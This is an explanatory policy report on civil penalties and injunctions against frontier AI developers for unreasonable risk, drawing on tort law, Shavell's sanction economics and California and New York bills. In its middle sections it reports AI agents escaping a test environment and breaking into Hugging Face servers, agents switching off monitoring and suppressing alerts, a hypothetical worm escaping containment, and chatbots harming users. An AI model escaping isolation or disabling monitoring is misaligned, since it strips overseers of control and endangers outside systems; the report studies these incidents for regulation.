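# Penalizing AI developers for creating unreasonable risk before any harm occurs

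## How the law can act before anyone is injured

Enforcement before harm means holding a company to account for creating a danger, whether or not an accident follows. Traffic police and restaurant inspectors do something similar. A public authority, typically a regulator or an attorney general (a government's chief legal officer), asks a court for a money penalty, an order to change the conduct, or both. In artificial intelligence, this concerns the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most of the legal ideas involved are much older than AI, but tort law, one of the oldest, generally applies only after someone has been injured.

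### Why a negligence claim needs an injury

Tort law is the body of mostly judge-made rules under which people can sue those who have wronged them. Its most general claim is negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone must take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property, and that a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. AI developers already owe this duty. To win a negligence claim, the person suing (the plaintiff) must show that the defendant breached the duty, that she was injured, and that the breach caused her injury. Courts usually test causation by asking whether the injury would have happened even if the defendant had taken reasonable care.

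If two drivers text while driving at full speed and only one hits a cyclist, both were equally careless. But only the driver who hit the cyclist owes damages, because damages replace what a victim has lost, and the other driver caused no loss.

The same holds for a developer. In one hypothetical case from van der Merwe and his co-authors, researchers assessing a new model prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm finds a hole in the company's containment measures, escapes, spreads to millions of machines and causes extensive property damage, for which the company may be liable. If the worm instead had a bug and stopped working on the first outside machine it reached, before damaging anything, the company's precautions would have been just as bad, but there would be no plaintiff and the company would owe no damages. Tort law would also give the company no reason to disclose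 publicly what happened.

Negligence law excludes some actual harms as well as near misses. It covers physical injury and property damage, but it covers financial loss and emotional distress only in narrow circumstances, as Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In his example, an AI sales agent malfunctions because its developer was negligent and defrauds a customer, who may have no negligence claim against the developer under existing doctrine. Victims may also be unable to prove causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that if a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was.

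Stricter liability would still require harm. Under strict liability, which courts apply to a few activities such as storing explosives in populated areas, a defendant pays even if it took all due care, but only for harm it has caused. Ramakrishnan proposes that a plaintiff should reach a jury by showing that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, without further evidence of the developer's carelessness, but the plaintiff would still have to prove injury and causation. He also lists statutory additions that legislatures might consider, such as extra damages against developers that failed to investigate harmful incidents or to hire independent evaluators, but all of them apply only to developers that have already tortiously injured someone.

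Under private law, a person threatened by a dangerous activity can sometimes ask a court to stop it before anyone is injured. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of a court forbidding an owner to keep ferocious dogs. This remedy works when a neighbour can see the dogs, but it is much harder to use when the danger is a model inside a company's data centre and the people at risk are the public at large.

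### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

Shavell, of Harvard Law School, sorts legal methods by when they apply, as driving illustrates. Before the act, the state can bar a person from driving until she has passed a test and holds a licence. After the act but before any harm, it can fine her for speeding on an empty street. After harm, the person she ran into can claim compensation for his broken leg and damaged car. The fine is an act-based sanction, which punishes the conduct regardless of the result, while the crash claim is a harm-based one. Shavell's own example of an act-based sanction is a fine for a hotel that operates without the sprinklers a safety rule requires, even though no fire has broken out.

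Different areas of law occupy different parts of this scheme. The following is Shavell's classification, leaving out contract law:

| Method | When it applies | Form | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tort law | After harm | Money | Private party |
| Safety regulation | Before and after acts | Various | Public authority |
| Injunction | Before and after acts | Various | Private party |
| Criminal law | Before acts, after acts and after harm | Various | Public authority |

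Shavell treats injunctions as something private parties seek. Public authorities can seek them too, and the category should include those injunctions because this report's subject depends on them.

The AI counterpart of a driving licence would be a requirement that companies get a regulator's permission before they develop or deploy systems that are especially likely to pose serious national security risks. A ban would also apply at that stage. Penalties and injunctions apply later, in response to careless conduct, and damages come last, after harm has occurred. A legislature's reasons for preferring one stage to another are largely economic, and depend on who knows how dangerous the act is and whether the threat of paying later is enough to make a company careful.

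The moments are less distinct than they appear in the driving example. Someone without a licence can still drive and be fined for it, which is a sanction after the act. A fence around a reservoir or a lock on a power plant's doors, two of Shavell's other examples, physically prevents the act. "Before" and "after" also depend on which act is meant. Shavell's model assumes a single act, such as firing a gun, but he notes that a fuller model would allow for several, so that the state might prevent the shot because the person had already brandished the weapon. A frontier developer performs a long series of acts. If a court forbids it to release a model because its testing was reckless, the order comes after the testing and before the release.

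OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also likened AI safeguards to better roads and the enforcement of seat belt and traffic laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). "The goal wasn't to stop people from driving," they wrote, arguing for wide access to AI. The comparison does not commit them to supporting penalties on developers, but seat belt and speeding laws do penalize people whether or not they crash.

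### Penalties, injunctions and unreasonable risk

A civil penalty is money that a person or company pays to the state for breaking a statute. It requires neither a criminal conviction nor a measurement of any victim's loss. The statute usually sets a maximum for each violation, sometimes for each day it continues. A civil penalty can therefore be large even when no harm has occurred, whereas damages go to the victim and depend on the size of the loss, so they are normally zero when there is no loss.

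An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A company that disobeys one faces punishment for contempt of court. Unlike a penalty for past conduct, an injunction governs what the company does next. A court might order it to repair a leaky test environment, or to keep a model switched off until the repair is done.

Both remedies require a definition of the wrong. Many proposals define it as creating an unreasonable risk, meaning one that a careful developer would have reduced, given the likelihood and severity of the harm, the cost of reducing the risk and the benefits of the activity. Suppose that the hotel, without sprinklers, has a 1 percent chance of a fire that would cause $50 million in damage, and that sprinklers costing $100,000 would prevent nearly all of that damage. The expected loss without sprinklers is $500,000, five times what they cost. A careful owner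 would install them, and an owner who doesn't has taken an unreasonable risk even if the hotel never burns. Some risk of fire remains with sprinklers, but the law tolerates it because people need lodging.

That last element matters a good deal for AI. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter rules partly because it can take account of benefits to people other than the developer, and a statute built on unreasonable risk can do the same. In effect, such a statute keeps negligence's requirements of a duty of care and a breach but drops injury and causation. The risk can't be calculated as it was for the hotel, however, because fires are common enough for insurers to count, while nobody has comparable records for the gravest accidents that a frontier model might cause.

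### What a frontier developer does, and where outsiders face risk

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Statutes usually identify these companies by the computing power they use and by their revenue or spending. For instance, a federal discussion draft of June 2026 applied its binding duties only to "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

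The first stage is training, which sets the model's weights, the vast array of numbers that turns an input into an output. The weights start out more or less random. A learning algorithm gives the model text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. After a very large number of repetitions, the developer trains the model further, often by trial and error, rewarding it for solving problems or completing tasks. Nobody programs the resulting behaviour directly, and even the developer largely cannot determine it by inspecting the weights. Outsiders already face some risk at this stage. An insider or a hostile state may steal the weights, and a model that learns by acting on computers may act on the wrong ones. Some researchers also argue that training for long, strategic tasks will make models more prone to deceive,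 though the experimental evidence so far is disputed.

The company then tests the model, partly to find out what dangerous things it can do. Such a test has to let the model attempt them, so safety depends heavily on how well the test environment is isolated. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Other incidents may have had no victim. According to the state complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed attacks. Any that injured nobody would be real cases like the hypothetical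 worm that never spread beyond its first machine.

Developers also use their strongest models inside the company, often before the public sees them. Ramakrishnan writes that they do this mainly to speed up and automate AI research, and also to test and monitor other models. Because this use involves no sale or customer, rules written for products on the market may not cover it. The danger to outsiders is that a model with access to the company's systems does something its operators neither intended nor noticed. California says in its complaint that OpenAI found agents in internal use able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

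Once a model is released, there are two further dangers, that users may misuse it and that it may malfunction while they are using it. How much control the developer keeps depends on the kind of release. If people can reach the model only through a website or a programming interface, the developer can watch for suspicious use, correct faults and cut off access. It can also start with a few trusted users, such as the operators of critical infrastructure, so that they have time before wider release to repair weaknesses that the model could exploit. If the developer posts the weights online, anyone can copy them and, with modest skill, train the safeguards away. The developer cannot retrieve those copies, even if a court later issues an injunction.

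Most harms from released models are ordinary in scale, with identifiable victims. The Associated Press reported that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over allegations that its chatbot harmed users, including by coaching people to kill themselves. Frontier safety laws aim mainly at catastrophic harm, for which they set a high threshold. The June draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counted only if it came from a model helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack, or taking harmful action on its own without meaningful human oversight.

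### The position in December 2026

California's frontier safety law is in force, New York and Illinois have passed laws of their own, and the European Union's AI Act governs the development of general-purpose models. Congress has enacted nothing comparable. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on catastrophic risk described in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), is still pending, and one of its two authors is reworking it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. On 16 November California sued OpenAI under older, more general state law, asking for civil penalties and injunctions. No court has yet ruled on whether the company broke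 that law.

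## Choosing between sanctions for conduct and sanctions for harm

A legislature that wants developers to take more care can penalize careless conduct or the harm it causes. Economists have compared the two approaches for about fifty years. Donald Wittman described the choice in 1977 as one between monitoring inputs (what a company does) and monitoring outputs (what results). Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations that should decide it: whether the state or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether it might never be sued, and what each system costs to run. He later extended the comparison to criminal enforcement, injunctions and corrective taxes in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993). The analysis usually starts with a simple case in which the timing of the sanction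 makes no difference.

### When the two deter equally

Obidzinski (2016) points out in *Act-Based Sanctions* that if an act is certain to cause harm, punishing the act is equivalent to punishing the harm. The two differ only when the harm is uncertain. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, describe a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The tank has a 10 percent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm, so the expected harm (the average over many such tanks) is $1 million. The state can fine the owner $10 million if the tank ruptures, or $1 million for using the tank, whether or not it ruptures. An owner who cares only about averages faces the same expected cost of $1 million either way, and will use the tank only if doing so saves more than that.

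Suppose skipping a precaution causes harm of size *h* with probability *p*. A fine of *ph* every time a company skips the precaution costs it as much, on average, as a fine of *h* only when harm occurs. If skipping the precaution saves the company *c*, then under either rule it skips the precaution only when *c* is greater than *ph*. In that case the precaution costs more than the harm it would prevent on average, so economists would not want the company to take it.

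Act-based sanctions, like harm-based ones, can be strict or fault-based. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, explains that under a strict act-based rule a company pays the expected harm of every risky act, including acts whose benefits outweigh the risk. Under a fault-based rule it pays only when the expected harm exceeds the benefit. A penalty for unreasonable risk is fault-based, so its exact size matters less. A strict fine that is too high discourages worthwhile acts, whereas a company can avoid a fault-based fine of any size by behaving reasonably. This holds only if courts can reliably tell reasonable behaviour from unreasonable.

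The equivalence between the two kinds of sanction depends on some generous assumptions. It assumes that the company is risk-neutral and can pay even the larger fine, and that punishing it costs the state nothing. It also assumes that everyone agrees on the probability of harm and that the state finds dangerous acts as easily as it finds accidents. If some violations go undetected, fines have to be larger to compensate. Dropping these assumptions one at a time shows when a legislature should prefer one sanction to the other.

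### When the company cannot pay

Suppose a frontier developer is deciding whether to install a $600 million safeguard. Skipping it adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 billion of harm. The added expected harm is $1 billion, so a careful developer would install the safeguard.

Now suppose that this developer has $50 billion in assets, and that it would owe damages only for a catastrophe that the safeguard would have prevented. The developer cannot lose more than its $50 billion, however large the court's award, so its expected liability for skipping the safeguard is 1 percent of that, or $500 million. If it considers only its own money, it will skip the safeguard, because doing so leaves it $100 million better off on average.

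If skipping is certain to be penalized, a penalty above $600 million changes the developer's choice. The table compares the rules as if each were the only sanction in force.

| Rule | Expected cost of skipping | Cost of the safeguard | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanction | $0 | $600 million | Skips |
| Damages after harm, if it could pay in full | $1 billion | $600 million | Installs |
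| Damages after harm, with $50 billion in assets | $500 million | $600 million | Skips |
| Certain penalty equal to the expected harm | $1 billion | $600 million | Installs |

These figures are hypothetical, but Shavell illustrates the same mechanism with smaller ones. In his example, an act brings a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The threat of damages deters a person only if he has assets of at least 500, because a 10 percent chance of losing 500 offsets the benefit of 50. A fine of 100 that is sure to be imposed for the act deters anyone with assets of at least 50. Damages would deter the developer only if it had at least $60 billion, while the penalty would deter a company with little more than $600 million.

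Economists call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it causes, so liability does not fully deter it. Even a company as rich as the developer with $50 billion is judgment-proof against a $100 billion catastrophe, though not against a $10 billion one. In general, damages give a company too little reason to take a precaution when its assets are below *c*/*p*, the cost of the precaution divided by the reduction in the probability of harm. Rare and very large harms are therefore the hardest to deter in this way. Suppose skipping the safeguard added only half a percentage point of risk, but the catastrophe would do $200 billion of harm. The expected harm would still be $1 billion, but the developer would need $120 billion in assets before damages deterred it.

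Shavell thinks that much of existing safety regulation exists because companies can cause more harm than they can pay for. A cinema fire, a nuclear accident or a batch of contaminated food could kill more people than the business responsible could compensate. Liability insurance can narrow the gap, but only if insurers will sell enough of it. Limited assets are the clearest reason for preferring act-based sanctions, provided the penalty exceeds what the company saves by skipping precautions. Statutory maximums may keep penalties below that level.

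### Risk aversion, costs and information

Risk-averse people dislike a large, unlikely loss more than a smaller, more likely loss with the same average. In Shavell's example, a 20 percent chance of a $1,000 sanction deters such a person more than a 40 percent chance of a $500 one, although both average $200. Harm-based sanctions, which are larger and less likely, therefore deter risk-averse people more for the same average sanction. But bearing risk makes risk-averse people worse off, and act-based sanctions can deter them equally while imposing less of it, so Polinsky and Shavell count risk aversion in favour of act-based sanctions. The effect is probably modest for a large company whose shareholders have diversified investments. It matters less still under a fault rule, since a company that takes due care risks a sanction only if the court makes a mistake.

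Sanctions for harm, however, cost less to impose. *The Scope of Punishment* (Garoupa and Obidzinski, 2006) finds that in the simple model, act-based sanctions punish more people, each less severely. If a hundred firms use the substandard tank, the state can collect a hundred fines of $1 million for using it or about ten fines of $10 million for the harm it causes. The revenue is the same, but fining the act takes ten times as many cases, each of which needs investigators, lawyers and judges. Shavell guesses that courts would have at least a thousand times as many cases if they dealt with all the dangerous behaviour that tort law covers, such as driving badly or leaving pavements icy, rather than only the behaviour that hurts someone. The extra caseload is a much weaker objection when there are only a few frontier developers.

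Which sanction is better also depends on who knows more about the danger. If the state does not know how likely someone is to step on an exposed live wire, Shavell writes, it does better to wait, because an injury is evidence that the wire was dangerous. If the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not, it should intervene early, because the threat of later liability would not deter people much if they do not expect any harm. It could also tell users about the risk. A frontier developer looks more like the owner of the wire, because it has seen its own test results and knows which precautions it left out. But it may know more about its model than the state does and still be badly wrong about the probability of a catastrophe.

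If the government and the company disagree about the probability of harm, either sanction can still deter as well as it would if they agreed, provided the state can adjust the fine. *The structure of fines in the light of political competition* (Langlais and Obidzinski, 2014) gives the act-based fine, when detection is certain, as the government's estimate of the probability times the harm. The harm-based fine should equal the harm times the ratio of the government's estimate to the company's.

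Suppose the regulator thinks skipping the safeguard adds one percentage point of risk, while the developer thinks it adds a tenth of a point. A $1 billion penalty that is certain to be imposed still works, because the developer has to believe only that it will be penalized. A harm-based fine would have to be ten times the harm, or $1 trillion, to have the same effect. The developer has only $50 billion, so it would expect to lose $50 million and would readily skip the safeguard. An act-based penalty is therefore much better at deterring an overoptimistic developer, but if the developer's estimate is right, the penalty makes it spend too much on safeguards. Garoupa and Obidzinski conclude that when people disagree about the probability of harm, the choice depends on whether the enforcer or the average individual is better informed.

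The cost of finding violations can favour either sanctions for conduct or sanctions for harm, depending on the activity. According to Polinsky and Shavell, it may be easier to check whether an oil shipper maintains its holding tanks than to discover that one of its ships has leaked oil at sea. In contrast, police can easily catch a driver who has crashed, but not one who was only speeding. Shavell observes that safety regulators economize by concentrating on things that are easy to check. An inspector can see at once whether a hotel has sprinklers, but would have to watch continuously to know whether the staff use barbecue grills safely. Similarly, it is easier to check whether someone at an AI company ran a required test than whether anyone thought hard about the results.

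Harm-based sanctions also give developers a reason to limit damage after the risky conduct has occurred. If a model starts to malfunction, the prospect of paying damages gives its developer a reason to contain the harm, while a penalty already paid for releasing the model without adequate testing does not.

### When nobody is left to sue

The case for acting early is often put in a stronger form, that the worst catastrophes would destroy the means of punishing whoever caused them. The argument runs like this:

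1. Liability deters a company only to the extent that the company expects someone to sue, win and collect.
2. A sufficiently large catastrophe could kill the people who might have sued, bankrupt the company, or leave no court able to enforce a judgment.
3. A company therefore expects to pay little or nothing for the worst outcomes, however great the harm.
4. Before the catastrophe, the company still has money and the courts are still open.
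5. So if the law is to deter such outcomes at all, it must act on the conduct that makes them more likely.

The bankruptcy part of the argument is the best supported. It is another instance of the judgment-proof problem, which arises whenever the harm exceeds the company's assets, even without a collapse of civilization.

The claim that there would be no plaintiff is true only in extreme cases. An accident that killed 5,000 people would leave many survivors and relatives with a reason to sue, and so would most events that meet the statutory thresholds for catastrophic harm. Proving causation is a likelier obstacle, as with the stolen bank password. Shavell notes that it is hard to attribute cancers to a nuclear leak because cancer has many other causes, and that food poisoning can be hard to trace.

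A catastrophe that leaves no working court is rarer still, but it would also be the most harmful. If one in five of the catastrophes in the hypothetical would leave nobody able to collect damages, the developer's expected liability falls from $500 million to $400 million. If all of them would, it falls to zero, and the developer has no financial reason to install the safeguard. Its managers would still have a personal reason, since they might die too, but people who weigh only their own lives will accept a larger risk than people who must also weigh the lives of billions of others.

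Even if every premise is true, the argument supports more than penalties, because licensing requirements, bans and injunctions also work before harm occurs. Shavell generally advises preventing acts directly when sanctions are too weak to deter them, and he gives the example of an injunction against a firm that has few assets and could cause great harm. The argument is a good reason to intervene early, but it does not show that fines are the best way to do so or that a regulator can recognize the dangerous conduct.

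### What the regulator has to know

An authority that penalizes conduct before harm occurs has to estimate both the size of the harm and its probability, while one that waits can see how bad the harm was. Shavell regards this need for estimates as the main weakness of early intervention. He adds that courts find it harder to judge whether behaviour was dangerous when it caused no harm.

The objection is weaker against a penalty for unreasonable risk than against a strict charge on all risk. A court deciding an ordinary negligence case must also compare the activity's expected harm with its benefits, which requires knowing the probability of harm. Shavell acknowledges that fault-based liability requires this knowledge whether or not the harm has happened. A court that acts before an accident does, however, lack the evidence the accident would provide about what went wrong and how much damage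 it did.

The regulator doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk reduction either. The $600 million safeguard is worth installing if it removes more than 0.6 percentage points of risk from a $100 billion catastrophe. A regulator who estimates the reduction at 1 point when it is really 3 will still make the right decision. But if it is really 0.1, the safeguard prevents only $100 million of expected harm, and the penalty has made the developer waste $500 million. Frontier models have no accident record like that of hotel fires, so reasonable estimates could easily fall above or below 0.6 points.

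Shavell says that safety regulators have generally dealt with their ignorance by requiring only precautions they are fairly confident are worth taking. They require fire exits and sprinklers but do not usually regulate how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. The same approach to AI would favour penalizing developers who omit cheap safeguards. A $1 million precaution against a $100 billion catastrophe pays for itself if it lowers the probability by only 0.001 percentage points, so people who disagree widely about the risk can still agree that a careful developer would take it. The approach is much harder to apply to expensive safeguards, for which the estimate of the risk matters most.

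He would also like fines based on harm, or taxes equal to expected harm, to replace some regulation, because the state would not have to work out how companies should behave. For frontier developers, neither is an easy solution. A fine for a $100 billion harm would face the same $50 billion limit as damages, and to set a tax on expected harm, the state would still have to estimate the probability of that harm.

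Courts will also sometimes mistakenly clear a developer that skipped a worthwhile safeguard or penalize one that did nothing wrong. Polinsky and Shavell show that both kinds of mistake weaken deterrence. Wrongful acquittals lower the expected fine for misconduct and wrongful penalties raise it for good conduct, so each narrows the gap between the two. With certain detection, a fine *f* deters a violation only when the violation saves the developer less than (1 − *e* − *w*) × *f*, where *e* is the chance of wrongly clearing a guilty party and *w* is the chance of wrongly penalizing an innocent one.

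If the penalty is $1 billion and each kind of mistake happens 20 percent of the time, skipping the safeguard costs the developer $800 million on average. Installing it costs $600 million plus a 20 percent chance of a $1 billion penalty, which also averages $800 million. The developer therefore has no financial reason to install the safeguard, even though the penalty is well above its price.

The state could restore deterrence by raising the penalty to $2 billion, but a developer would then expect to pay $400 million even if it had installed the safeguard. Polinsky and Shavell note that wrongful penalties discourage people from taking part in useful activities, and that fear of them can lead people to take excessive precautions to look less guilty. For instance, a company might cancel a valuable medical model because it was unsure it could persuade a court that its testing was adequate. The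 objection is therefore strongest against large penalties for breaching vague standards, and much weaker when a company can easily show that it complied.

### Whether creating a risk is already wrong

So far this section has treated sanctions as a kind of price, but most people also expect punishment to be fair. If two developers with the same assets both skip the $600 million safeguard and only one causes the catastrophe, a harm-based rule takes all of that developer's $50 billion. The other keeps the $600 million it saved, although it made the same decision with the same information. An act-based penalty treats the two alike. It also avoids putting the whole burden on whoever is unlucky. If a hundred developers each added one percentage point of risk, an act-based rule would charge each $1 billion, while a harm-based rule would leave one, on average, owing $100 billion that it could not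 pay.

This reasoning is most convincing if the lucky developer has wronged the people it endangered. In *Is Risk a Harm?*, Finkelstein (2003) asks how the law should treat people who endanger others but hurt nobody, such as a driver who speeds down a street where children are playing, a doctor who operates while drunk, or a pilot who flies passengers without enough sleep. According to a student essay in *Lex Loci 2013*, she argues that exposure to risk should count as a form of harm equivalent to physical injury. She does not claim that courts already treat it this way. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, cite her among the scholars who describe harm as a general requirement of tort law.

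One objection, which the student essay also reports, appeals to determinism, the idea that earlier causes settle everything that happens. On this view, someone who knew all the facts could say in advance which children the speeding driver would hit. The others never had any chance of being injured, so it is hard to see what they have lost. Finkelstein replies that this matters only if injury is the one kind of harm that deserves compensation, which is the point in dispute. This reply answers the objection but does not yet give a positive reason to call risk a harm.

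*Risk, Death and Harm* (Adler, 2003) argues that imposing frequentist risk should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if tort and criminal liability require harmfulness. A person's frequentist risk of death is roughly the proportion of similar people in similar situations who die. That proportion can't be measured for a catastrophe that has never happened, so anyone who says that a developer endangered the public must mean something else by risk, probably a judgment from the available evidence.

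A civil penalty may not require settling whether risk is a harm. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, who never knows she was there. Rowe writes that Beth wrongs Adam on several plausible accounts, and that whether she also harms him is a further question. The wrong may be enough for a civil penalty, because the state is not seeking compensation on Adam's behalf and so does not need to put a value on what he lost.

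The same distinction limits what follows from the opposing view of tort law. *Unrealized Torts* (2002) argues that negligence law requires people to take care not to injure others, not to avoid creating risks. The article admits that this is hard to explain if the purpose of tort law is deterrence. The view makes more sense if the purpose is to give injured people a way to act against those who injured them. A legislature can accept this view and still authorize the state to penalize a developer that has injured nobody, just as criminal law punishes failed attempts.

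Existing law also takes luck into account. Shavell points out that courts punish murder more severely than attempted murder. An unlucky developer, whose carelessness causes harm, also has good reason to pay more in total because its victims need compensation. Treating careless developers alike is a reason to give them the same penalty for their conduct, but not to excuse the unlucky one from damages.

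### Using both kinds of sanction

A legislature can penalize both conduct and harm. Fire safety law does this, since an inspector can fine a restaurant that has no extinguishers and the victims of a fire can sue it. Shavell describes regulation as a backstop for cases in which liability fails, such as a restaurant with too little money for a lawsuit to deter it. Liability covers what inspectors cannot easily see or judge, such as oily rags in a storage cupboard. A frontier developer makes many small decisions that are similarly hard to inspect, such as which warning to follow up or how much access to give an agent. Its engineers are usually better placed than a regulator to make them.

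Damages also deal with the risk that remains after a company has taken every reasonable precaution. Polinsky and Shavell observe that a company that avoids all liability by meeting a standard of care will tend to do too much of the activity, because it does not pay for the harm that still occurs. A developer could test each model properly and still train or release too many, just as a careful driver may drive too much. Strict liability for harm would correct this, up to the limit of the company's assets, but ordinary negligence would not, since a careful developer owes nothing under it. The more dangerous an activity remains when done carefully, the more this correction matters.

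Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) offer another argument for combining regulation with liability. In their account, negligence liability alone leads companies to take the wrong amount of precaution when there is uncertainty, for instance about what a court will later consider careful, and regulation before the harm can correct this. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, call this result a conjecture and complete the argument by adding one mild premise. A safety standard combined with liability can also be less demanding than one used alone, because many companies will already exceed the minimum to avoid damages.

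*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches a similar conclusion for harms that money cannot fully repair, such as death and serious injury. In its model, where potential victims can limit their own exposure to the risk, negligence liability alone is inefficient, and the best policy may combine it with regulation. Money could not fully compensate the victims of an AI catastrophe either, but they may not be able to protect themselves as the model assumes. People can avoid a dangerous factory more easily than a pathogen or a power grid failure.

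For the developer with the $600 million safeguard, combining the sanctions reduces the penalty the state needs to impose. If the company expects to pay $500 million in damages if it skips the safeguard, adding a guaranteed penalty of slightly more than $100 million is enough to make it install the safeguard. If it expects that nobody will be able to collect damages, the penalty has to exceed $600 million.

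## Defining the violation

To penalize conduct before it causes harm, a legislature has to define the conduct. It can forbid developers to create an unreasonable risk and leave courts to decide which risks qualify. It can require particular steps, such as publishing a safety framework and following it. Or it can set a formula for weighing a model's benefits against its dangers. American lawmakers have tried all three approaches since 2024. The choice among them matters most when a developer has followed its own safety framework but the framework was inadequate.

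Suppose the developer that skipped the $600 million safeguard had published a framework promising to test each new model's hacking ability and to install the safeguard if the model solved more than 90 percent of the test problems. The company ran the test honestly, the model solved 85 percent, and the company released the model without the safeguard. A careful developer would have set the limit at 50 percent. The company kept its promise and no harm has occurred so far, but it added a percentage point to the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe.

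### Forbidding unreasonable risk

California lawmakers tried to make creating the risk itself unlawful with the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some modified versions of them.

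The bill's central provision barred a developer from releasing such a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". The ban also covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill did not define "unreasonable risk", so courts would probably have borrowed the meaning from negligence law.

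Other duties began before training. A developer had to take reasonable care to implement "appropriate measures" to prevent its models from posing unreasonable risks. A poorly secured test environment could therefore have violated the bill, even though the bill's main ban exempted evaluation.

The California Legislature also required the developer to write a safety protocol. The protections it described had to be good enough that a developer carrying them out would meet its duty of reasonable care, and specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of companies with similarly powerful models, though that comparison was not conclusive.

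As first introduced in the New York State Legislature, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act barred large developers from any deployment that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, and deployment included most internal use. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty for a violation even if no one had been hurt. New York enacted a revised version of the bill in 2025 and then replaced it with a quite different law.

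### Whether SB 1047 punished carelessness alone

Readers of SB 1047 have disagreed about whether the state could have punished a developer merely for being careless. The attorney general could sue "for a violation of this chapter", and releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was a violation even if it hurt nobody. But the main penalty, a percentage of the cost of the computing power used in training, was available only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or was one "that constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

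The final text of SB 1047 resolves most of the disagreement, because this condition applies to the main penalty, not to the violation. The separate paragraph authorizing "injunctive or declaratory relief" has no such condition. A court could therefore have ruled that a developer broke the law by carelessly releasing a dangerous model, and ordered it to withdraw the model, without being able to fine it.

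The attorney general might still have sought a fine under a clause allowing "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". That argument would probably have failed, since courts are reluctant to use a general clause to grant what a specific one withholds. The California Legislature also made auditors and operators of large computing clusters liable for penalties whether or not harm occurred, so it knew how to do the same for developers.

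The word "imminent" is harder to interpret. If it describes only "risk", then any "threat to public safety" would have been enough for a penalty, and a careless release that could lead to mass casualties is plausibly such a threat. If it also describes "threat", the danger had to be close at hand. No court will ever decide between these readings, but the narrower one is more convincing, because under the broader one the condition would exclude almost nothing. Even on the narrower reading, a model already on sale that could help someone build a weapon might count as an imminent danger before anyone had tried to use it that way.

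The harm condition, by contrast, was easy to meet. Any bodily injury or property damage caused by the violation was enough, even if it fell far below the threshold for critical harm. If the computer worm described earlier had escaped because of a violation and damaged one outsider's machine, its developer would have risked a penalty based on the cost of training the model. If the worm had stopped working before damaging anything, the developer would have risked the same penalty only if the danger was imminent. The bill thus kept some of the dependence on luck that act-based sanctions can remove.

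### Requiring a framework and holding the company to it

After the veto, California chose to regulate procedure. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from using its models internally.

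The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer:

- fails to publish or send a document that the law requires, or the document does not comply with the law
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about how it manages that risk or follows its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

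The state need not prove that any of these failures hurt someone. But no clause sets a standard for how good the framework must be. A company has to describe its approach to safeguards, and it can choose weak ones. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm above the statutory threshold. This definition determines what the framework must discuss, but does not forbid anyone to create the risk. The California Legislature found that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but findings are only a preamble, and the penalty clause does not mention care.

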